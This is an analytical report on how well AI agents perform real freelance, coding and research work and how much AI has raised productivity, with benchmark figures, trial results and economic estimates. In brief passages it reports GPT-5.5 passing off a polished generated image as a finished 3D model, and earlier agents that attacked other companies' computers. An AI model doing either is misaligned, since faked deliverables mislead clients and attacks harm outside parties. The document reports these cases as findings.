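At the launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These results came before GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase came from a better set-up. The first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. However,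 Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much the same set-up (Fable 5 had a larger budget because it costs more to run), so most of the difference between them probably comes from the models.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent to match human verdicts on older models, but the agent then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from the human judges. Judging the work properly means opening files in professional software, which agents still do badly. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but a client who opened the 3D model it was supposed to show would have noticed immediately that the model was crude and misshapen.

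Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything succeeded slightly more often. METR's time horizons depend on success falling as tasks get longer, which it does for software tasks, so a long horizon in software does not imply a similar one for freelance work in general. A current model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

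An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which is hard to judge by looking at the result, and projects that required talking to a client. Leaving out back-end programming may make models look worse, because they are good at programming, but leaving out client conversations probably makes them look better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as too self-contained to represent whole jobs, which also involve finding out what is wanted and fitting the work to a company's policies.

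AI's measured performance on real work depends heavily on the tasks chosen. In February 2026, when the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval. Experts judge both tests by comparing the AI's work with a person's, but GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, take people about seven hours each and come with all the necessary information. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI saturated such tests, jobs would change more than they would be replaced, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

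### Code that maintainers would accept

In open-source software, a project's maintainers give the equivalent of the client's verdict. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems without knowing who or what wrote them. The main analysis covered fixes that had already passed the hidden tests.

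The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had actually merged, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Some AI fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

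Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer test in which maintainers wrote the marking criteria for 150 tasks, and a solution fails if it misses any essential criterion. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026). Cognition sells coding agents, so it gains from attention to the problem, but it has no obvious reason to make the leading models look bad.

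People accept agents' code more often in practice. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study in which people merged about 80% of agents' pull requests. They could choose which tasks to delegate and could ask for corrections, and some were approving changes to projects they ran alone. The type of work also matters. Among the 33,000 pull requests covered by *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub* (2026), documentation changes were among the most successful, while bug fixes and performance improvements did worse. The 80% merge rate is good evidence that agents are useful to the people who supervise them, but only weak evidence that they could work unsupervised.

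### Two research questions

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend on work that is much harder to grade than a bug fix. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested such work by giving agents the central questions of two human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training examples.

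Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper, with almost no human help on the engineering. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

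The original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the question about data tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

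AI reviewers that the agents consulted had already raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw similar failures, but they have not reported results for newer models. They also point out that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving a fixed measure. If most progress depends on improving fixed measures, as Patel now suspects, agents could greatly speed up AI research without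 being able to write a good paper of this sort.

Several of these tests included Claude Opus 4.8, so its results roughly show how success varies with the task and the judge.

| Work | What decided success | Result for Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, with existing fixes within reach | Hidden tests | 87.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, with access to fixes blocked | Hidden tests | 73.0% |
| FrontierCode, all 150 tasks | Maintainers' criteria | 51.8% |
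| FrontierCode, hardest 100 tasks | Maintainers' criteria | 34.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Human comparison with a professional's work | 8.3% |
| Two research questions | Review by the original authors | Both rejected |

The tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, so stricter marking explains only part of the decline. Still, someone who knew only the first figure would have badly overestimated how well the model would do on the tasks further down.

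### How much a beaten test should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much saturation should count:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(saturation if AGI is near) / P(saturation if AGI is far)

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years. (The probabilities here are invented.) She gives AI a 90% chance of beating a hard mathematics test this year if AGI is that near, and still a 60% chance if it is further off, because developers can train for mathematics in either case. If AI beats the test, she should multiply her odds of 3 to 7 by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which gives 4.5 to 7, a probability of about 39%.

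A test of freelance work might change her estimate much more. If she thinks the test has a 50% chance of being beaten this year if AGI is near, and only a 5% chance if it is far, then seeing it beaten would multiply her odds that AGI is near by ten and raise her probability to 81%. When an optimist and a sceptic disagree about a benchmark, they are often disagreeing about the ratio between these two chances, and they would make more progress by arguing about it directly.

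Several beaten tests are weaker evidence that AGI is near if AI systems beat them all for the same reason. Five independent results like the one on the mathematics test would raise Maya's estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 30% to about 76%. But if one improvement in training on checkable problems produced all five, she would learn little from the last four. Traders had given the FrontierMath result a 4% chance, but however surprising it was, it should raise her estimate only if it was more likely with AGI near than with AGI far.

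The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. On Maya's numbers, the mathematics test had a 10% chance of remaining unbeaten through the year if AGI was near and a 40% chance if it was far. If it had remained unbeaten, her probability that AGI was near would have fallen from 30% to about 10%. She cannot count that result as evidence that AGI is far away and then dismiss the test when it is beaten. A sceptic can consistently say that FrontierMath has nothing to do with AGI, but then the 5% score in July 2025 was no evidence of a long wait.

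### When it is fair to change the standard

Patel defended moving the goalposts by saying that models had passed the earlier milestones and still could not do most jobs. He has a point, because a test used as a stand-in for something harder to measure can turn out to be a poor guide to it. If a company hired translators by vocabulary test and found that the top scorers translated terribly, it would be right to ask for a sample translation next time, although the scores would still be evidence that those applicants knew a lot of words.

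Sceptics can avoid abusing this freedom by naming the new standard in advance, as Patel and Marcus did. Optimists can lower the standard, as Brockman did when he spoke of an AGI era even though Astra fell short of the AGI he had described a few months earlier.

The Remote Labor Index may be the next benchmark that agents beat. If they reach 90% on it, sceptics will probably reply that a project with a complete brief is much easier than a job. That objection would be fair, because Brand and Burnham had already made it in February 2026, when the best agent was completing about 4% of the projects.

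## What happens to output when workers use AI

An agent that fails most freelance projects when it works alone can still save time for a person who checks and corrects it. To find out how much, some researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks. This is the best way to show that AI caused a difference, but these experiments tend to be small. Other researchers track thousands of workers as they adopt AI. These studies show what happens to the finished product, but early adopters may differ from everyone else. Most of the good evidence is about software, because nearly every step of programming leaves a record.

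### METR's trials of experienced programmers

The first experiments found productivity gains. The Decoder lists one in which programmers with an AI assistant completed a clearly defined task 55.8% faster, and a set of three company trials in which they finished about 26% more tasks.

In a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI under harder conditions. Sixteen developers, who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, using AI to produce more code or split one job into several couldn't by itself improve the result.

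Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. If a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, a developer who believed AI had saved 20% would think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not simply bad at judging time.

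Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that AI had less to add, and it often missed unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warned that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might benefit much more.

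The trial used tools from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this time AI cut the original group's time by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new group's by 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

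The true effect was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut her total time by 67%, but if she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show a cut of 10%.

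Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

When people refuse to work without AI, one solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, and because everyone had AI, it can't show how much faster either model makes people than they would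 be without AI.

### Feeling faster

People still report much larger productivity gains than anyone has measured. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model in October 2026 said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

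The staff may have been right about some tasks. Someone might use AI to make a chart in five minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, a 60-fold speedup. But if she would never have made the chart by hand, it probably wasn't worth five hours of her time. METR therefore asked separately, in its May 2026 survey, how much faster AI made people and how much more valuable their work became. METR (2026) still considers such surveys flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

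### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, and chose merged pull requests as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company over that period, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised developers' output by 46% on this measure. Two stricter methods gave average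 increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute some of AI's effect in early 2026 to general trends. AI very likely helped, but they can't say exactly how much.

People who must meet a numerical target often do so without achieving its purpose. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

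The gain was about 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it might have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown in large, mature projects. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

The extra code created a lot of work for reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they left written comments on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for this, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end.

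Despite this, developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes. This suggests that sudden failures didn't become more common, but the measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. Data from other companies are less encouraging. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites the company Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers. Individual developers had become more productive, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than productivity.

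He et al. regard their company as a nearly ideal case because it had many new projects, did not limit spending on AI tools and pushed hard for their adoption. They therefore treat its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. To check that they weren't just measuring bursts of enthusiasm, they made the same comparison for people who bought a GitHub subscription with no AI features. Those people became more active for a few weeks and then returned to normal, whereas the AI users' gains lasted for at least 30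 weeks.

The gains were much smaller for work closer to a finished product. The table shows how much each kind of tool added 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage of work | Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
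| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Including the further effect of autonomous agents, commits rose by a total of 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Lines of code are a poor measure of output because agents write longer code than people do. But each commit or release counts once, however long its code is, and the gains also shrank between those stages.

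The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, and found that the total had not risen in any of the three app stores with usable data. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been bad, or people may not have found them among all the others.

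The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which might be more valuable to them than a new phone app. Most of its data on individual developers also predate the models of mid-2026.

Gains may grow over time because people learn to use the tools or because the models improve. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output kept rising for at least nine months after adoption, but the models were improving in the same months, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gains levelled off under one pair of models, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models were the main cause, in which case output should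 keep rising as models improve.

### An experiment with consultants

*Does AI Actually Increase Productivity?* (Brody, 2025) describes the best-known large experiment outside software, which involved 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 and others no AI, as reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product, those with AI completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced better answers.

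The researchers had chosen another task to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to notice that details in interview notes changed the meaning of figures in a spreadsheet. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

The study came out in 2026, but the experiment took place in 2023, and a current model might well handle the spreadsheet. The more lasting result is that skilled people followed a model's advice on a task it could not do. An average gain in speed can therefore hide serious mistakes, unless workers can tell which tasks suit the model. The experiment also didn't measure whether clients would have benefited from the consultants' answers.

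### Why gains shrink on the way to a product

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If AI makes a person s times as fast at a fraction f of a job, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI doubles a worker's speed on tasks that take up 30% of her hours. Those tasks now take 15% of her original hours and the rest still take 70%, so she finishes in 85% of the time. She is about 18% faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, she would be only about 43% faster.

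| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 10 times | No limit |

AI can also add work. If the same worker spends 10% of her original hours on prompting and checking, her gain falls from 18% to about 5%. If she spends 20%, she is about 5% slower than without AI. Something like this probably happened to the developers in METR's first trial.

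A product usually has to pass through several stages, each of which needs some human effort. Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to their data on autocomplete. If every quantity is measured relative to its level before AI, and people put in the same effort as before, the model amounts to

output of a stage = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where the input is the output of the previous stage. The exponent of −3 means that more code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into something finished. For example, autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then predicts 1.55 times as many files, close to the 1.51 in the data. Applying it four more times gives 9% more releases, compared with the 10% that Demirer and colleagues found.

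If AI could write unlimited code but do nothing else, Demirer and colleagues' model would still predict only about 9.5% more releases. Agents raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, so its exact predictions don't mean much, but it shows why writing code faster might barely affect the number of finished products.

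Code review is the clearest remaining bottleneck, since code that agents write in minutes may wait days for somebody to read it. Testing is another, because developers still have to find out whether a product works and whether anyone likes it, then improve it. Large teams also have to agree on what to build. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports that some companies have tried to reduce this coordination by using AI to summarise what several experts might say, so that one person can take on a project.

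Demand is a different kind of limit, since doubling the number of apps does not double the hours people spend on their phones. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but the many little-read extra titles together still benefited readers. Demirer and colleagues, who cite that study, found no sign of a similar benefit in the app stores.

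### What the bottlenecks say about AGI

Many of these bottlenecks exist because current systems can do only part of a job. If an agent wrote code as reliably as the best engineer, tested it properly and understood what customers wanted, people would need to check its work much less. To that extent, the small rise in releases is evidence that the systems in these studies were well short of AGI.

However, firms' rules and habits cause some of the delay. Suppose a change to a payroll program takes ten days from request to release: two for writing, one for testing, three waiting for review, two waiting for security approval and two waiting for the company's next release date. An agent that only did the writing, instantly, would cut this to eight days. If the company also trusted it to do the testing and review instantly, the change would take four days. Those four days would remain until the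 company changed its rules, however intelligent the system was.

Human-level ability alone would not exempt an AI system from review, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, where someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. Companies check the work of good engineers, so they would presumably check the work of an equally good machine. But if they allowed it, another copy of the machine could do the checking immediately.

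In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer similarly says that some bottlenecks are tasks AI does badly, while others come from ways of working that predate AI. He suggests smaller teams, with more people assigned to the later stages.

Firms can sometimes change their review habits quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within months. But this doesn't show that the human reviewers had been unnecessary, because faults they would have caught may appear later. A better test would be to choose at random which code changes a human must review, then compare how many faults each group causes over the following year. If the groups did equally well, human review would have been mostly a habit. If the changes without human review caused many more faults, the need for human reviewers would reflect a real weakness in the AI.

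Modest gains in output are a poor guide to how long AGI will take. A system that instantly did the tasks that fill 90% of a worker's time would make the worker ten times as fast, and one that also did the other 10% would remove the limit the worker's speed places on output. Output could rise slowly for years and then very quickly once AI could do the last few tasks. How soon that happens depends on how hard those tasks are, which the gains so far do not show.

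## Whether small economy-wide effects mean AGI is distant

Software teams have written much more code with AI but released only somewhat more software, and the gains across whole economies are smaller still. Some sceptics take these modest gains as evidence that AGI is a long way off, but many economists would expect small effects this early from any new technology, however good.

### The national figures

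US productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown faster in recent years. Staff at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect had been small so far, and that the faster growth probably came from factors that predated the spread of generative AI. They published in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. They also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, most of them still to come.

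If AI were already raising productivity a lot, the gains should appear first in the industries whose work it can do. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, found that productivity grew faster in industries highly exposed to AI, such as information, finance and professional services. But productivity trends in more and less exposed industries had been fairly steady over time, so AI need not be the cause.

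Keynes's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* describes more encouraging evidence from economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. They found that industries whose workers said AI saved them the most time had also grown unusually fast compared with their own trend from 2015 to 2019. This comparison allows for some long-standing differences between industries. However, Keynes warns against taking the workers' estimates too literally, and innovative industries may adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons.

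British productivity has recently grown by about 1.5% a year, compared with the 1% that the Bank of England assumes is normal, according to its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank thinks most of the extra growth is temporary. Firms had kept more staff than they needed in 2022 and 2023, when hiring was difficult, and have since let staff numbers fall. Productivity growth also picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, which are less exposed to AI. The Bank attributes only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of annual growth since early 2024 to AI.

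An effect this small is hard to distinguish from errors in the statistics. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office announced a better way of counting hours worked, which raised its estimate of average annual productivity growth between 2009 and 2024 from about 0.5% to nearly 1%. The correction was several times as large as AI's estimated contribution.

AI has had a larger effect on GDP, but mainly because companies are spending heavily to build it. The Bank estimates that new AI-related activity accounted for just under a fifth of British growth since the start of 2026, and most of that came from developing and installing AI rather than from making its users more productive. In the United States, spending on software and computer equipment has also added to growth, although imports of the equipment cancelled out much of the gain in some quarters. GDP would include this spending even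 if the AI later turned out to be useless.

### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. More than 90% saw no effect on employment. The average estimated productivity gain was 0.29% over the whole three years.

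That average is only approximate, because executives chose from five broad answers. The researchers counted a gain of under 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%, so a 30% gain would have counted as only 7.5%. An executive who suspected a gain of half a percent might have answered "none". If all of the 11% who reported an effect had reported a gain of under 5%, the average would have been 0.11 × 2.5%, or about 0.28%. Still, large gains can't have been common if about nine in ten executives reported no effect.

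By November 2026, British firms put the gain at about 0.5% over three years, up from below 0.3% in the earlier survey. Their expectations have also risen, from 1.9% over the next three years to about 0.9 percentage points a year. In MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, says an earlier forecast of 0.6% a year "is really a lot".

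Executives' survey estimates of AI's effect are partly guesses, because they can't observe how their firms would have done without it. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. The programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much time AI saved them. The true effect could therefore be even smaller than the survey estimates.

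### How much firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American firms used it, whereas the US Census Bureau's figure for December 2025 was 18%. The Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks, while Yotzov and colleagues also counted robotics and older kinds of machine learning. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the Census figure had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

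Many firms that use AI don't use it much. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it at work. PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown ‘Zero’ Payoff Outside Tech* (2026) describes a separate survey in which 89% of executives said that part of their business used AI agents. But 78% would only let agents read company systems, 18% would let them carry out tasks with a person's approval, and 2% would let them run routine work on their own. Firms may be too cautious, or they may have noticed how unpredictably agents fail, but very few have tried using an agent as they would use an employee.

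The evidence on jobs is mixed. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by Stanford University's Erik Brynjolfsson and others that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%. An August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. A Danish study found almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024.

The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England* reports that British vacancies fell by 15% over three years in the jobs most exposed to AI, but also by 6% in the least exposed. The Bank's business contacts say AI makes firms less likely to hire or to replace staff who leave, but so far not much more likely to dismiss people. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on employment is still small. A system that could replace capable workers in general would probably have affected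 experienced staff as well as recent graduates.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists often estimate the effect of AI on a whole economy with a simple formula:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all work by a fifth, the economy can produce the same output with about 2% fewer resources. It can then use the saved resources to produce more, if the people whose time AI has saved find equally valuable work to do.

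Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this approach in 2024 to estimate the effect of AI over ten years. He began with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision suggested that only about 23% of these would be worth automating within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-service staff suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Because labour is only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, he reduced this to a total saving of about 14.4%. The gain is then

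0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade. In the article, as quoted by Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Acemoglu wrote that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

The result depends almost entirely on the two inputs, which are invented in every row of this table except the first. Multiplying them is accurate only when the change is small. If the economy keeps using tasks in the same proportions, the more exact gain is 1 / (1 − share × saving) − 1, which is much higher than the product for large changes.

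| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Share × saving | More exact gain | Average growth a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 257% | 13.6% |

Other economists have used different inputs and reached very different answers. One group used Acemoglu's framework and estimated a gain of around 1.1% over five years for Europe. In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade, or about 16% in total. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's because it is for labour productivity, which also rises when firms give workers more equipment, but this explains only part of the difference.

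Acemoglu's estimate isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because he assumed that AI would affect only 4.6% of tasks. AGI could affect most of the tasks in an office. His estimate is reasonable for tools like those of 2023, whose effects on writing and customer service the experiments had measured. Anyone who expects AGI within the decade would reject the 4.6% figure but accept his method of calculation.

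### Patel's case against slow adoption

Optimists often explain the small effects by saying that firms take years to adopt a new technology. Patel called this explanation "cope" in December 2025. He argued that a machine able to work as people do would spread very quickly, because it would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and pick up whatever its other copies had already learned. Employers could also avoid the risk of a bad hire by running another copy of an AI worker they were already happy with.

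He also quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who compared AGI to skilled and enterprising immigrants. Byrnes wrote that these immigrants start contributing to an economy almost immediately, without waiting for firms to redesign themselves. They learn how their new workplace operates and fit in, and he thought AGI could do the same.

This is a strong reply to the claim that firms already have AGI but haven't worked out how to use it. A good new employee can adapt to the work as it is, whereas a spreadsheet program is no use until people change how they work. Even if large firms were too slow or too cautious to hire AI workers, new companies could start with only AI workers and undercut them.

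However, some delays would affect even a perfect AI worker. A hospital or bank might need a regulator's permission to use it, and would have to know who was liable for its mistakes. It would also need evidence that the worker was safer than earlier agents, some of which had attacked other companies' computers. The first AGI might be so expensive to run, or need so many scarce chips, that only a few firms could use it. Soto and colleagues point out that a system may be able to do a task but not be worth deploying, because of the cost of running it and connecting it to a firm's own systems. These obstacles could delay the effects of AGI by months or years, but they would be a much weaker explanation for small effects after twenty years.

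Patel's argument also applies only to AI that can work like a person. Slow adoption is still a good explanation for the small effects of useful but limited tools, which do require people to reorganise their work. Patel could therefore be right that current systems are not AGI, even if they eventually do much more for productivity than they have so far, as the economists expect.

### AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages

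Patel's other evidence is how little AI companies earn. Knowledge workers are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, and he thought firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025 he said the companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" too low, or about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if their AI could do that work. This was an exaggeration, because OpenAI alone had reached annualised revenue of over $20 billion in 2025, which is more than a 1,500th of knowledge workers' pay if that pay totals $30 trillion.

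The gap has since narrowed a lot. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that makes

$135 billion / $30 trillion ≈ 0.45%

or about one dollar for every $220 of wages. If knowledge workers earn $10 trillion, the share is 1.35%, and if they earn $50 trillion it is 0.27%. Neither revenue figure is audited. Annualised revenue usually multiplies a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it can overstate what a company will actually earn. The two figures also cover different dates, and the total leaves out Google, Microsoft and the Chinese companies.

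Revenue would need about four and a half more doublings to reach a tenth of $30 trillion. It would get there in about 2031 if it doubled every year, or by the end of 2028 if it doubled every six months. Few companies sustain such growth for long once they are this large. Asianet Newsable's *Apollo’s Torsten Slok Warns AI Has Delivered ‘Zero Financial Payoff’ Outside Tech* reports that a tenth of firms account for more than 95% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that investors' money backs most of the very biggest spenders on AI. If those investors stop funding these companies, some of the revenue could disappear.

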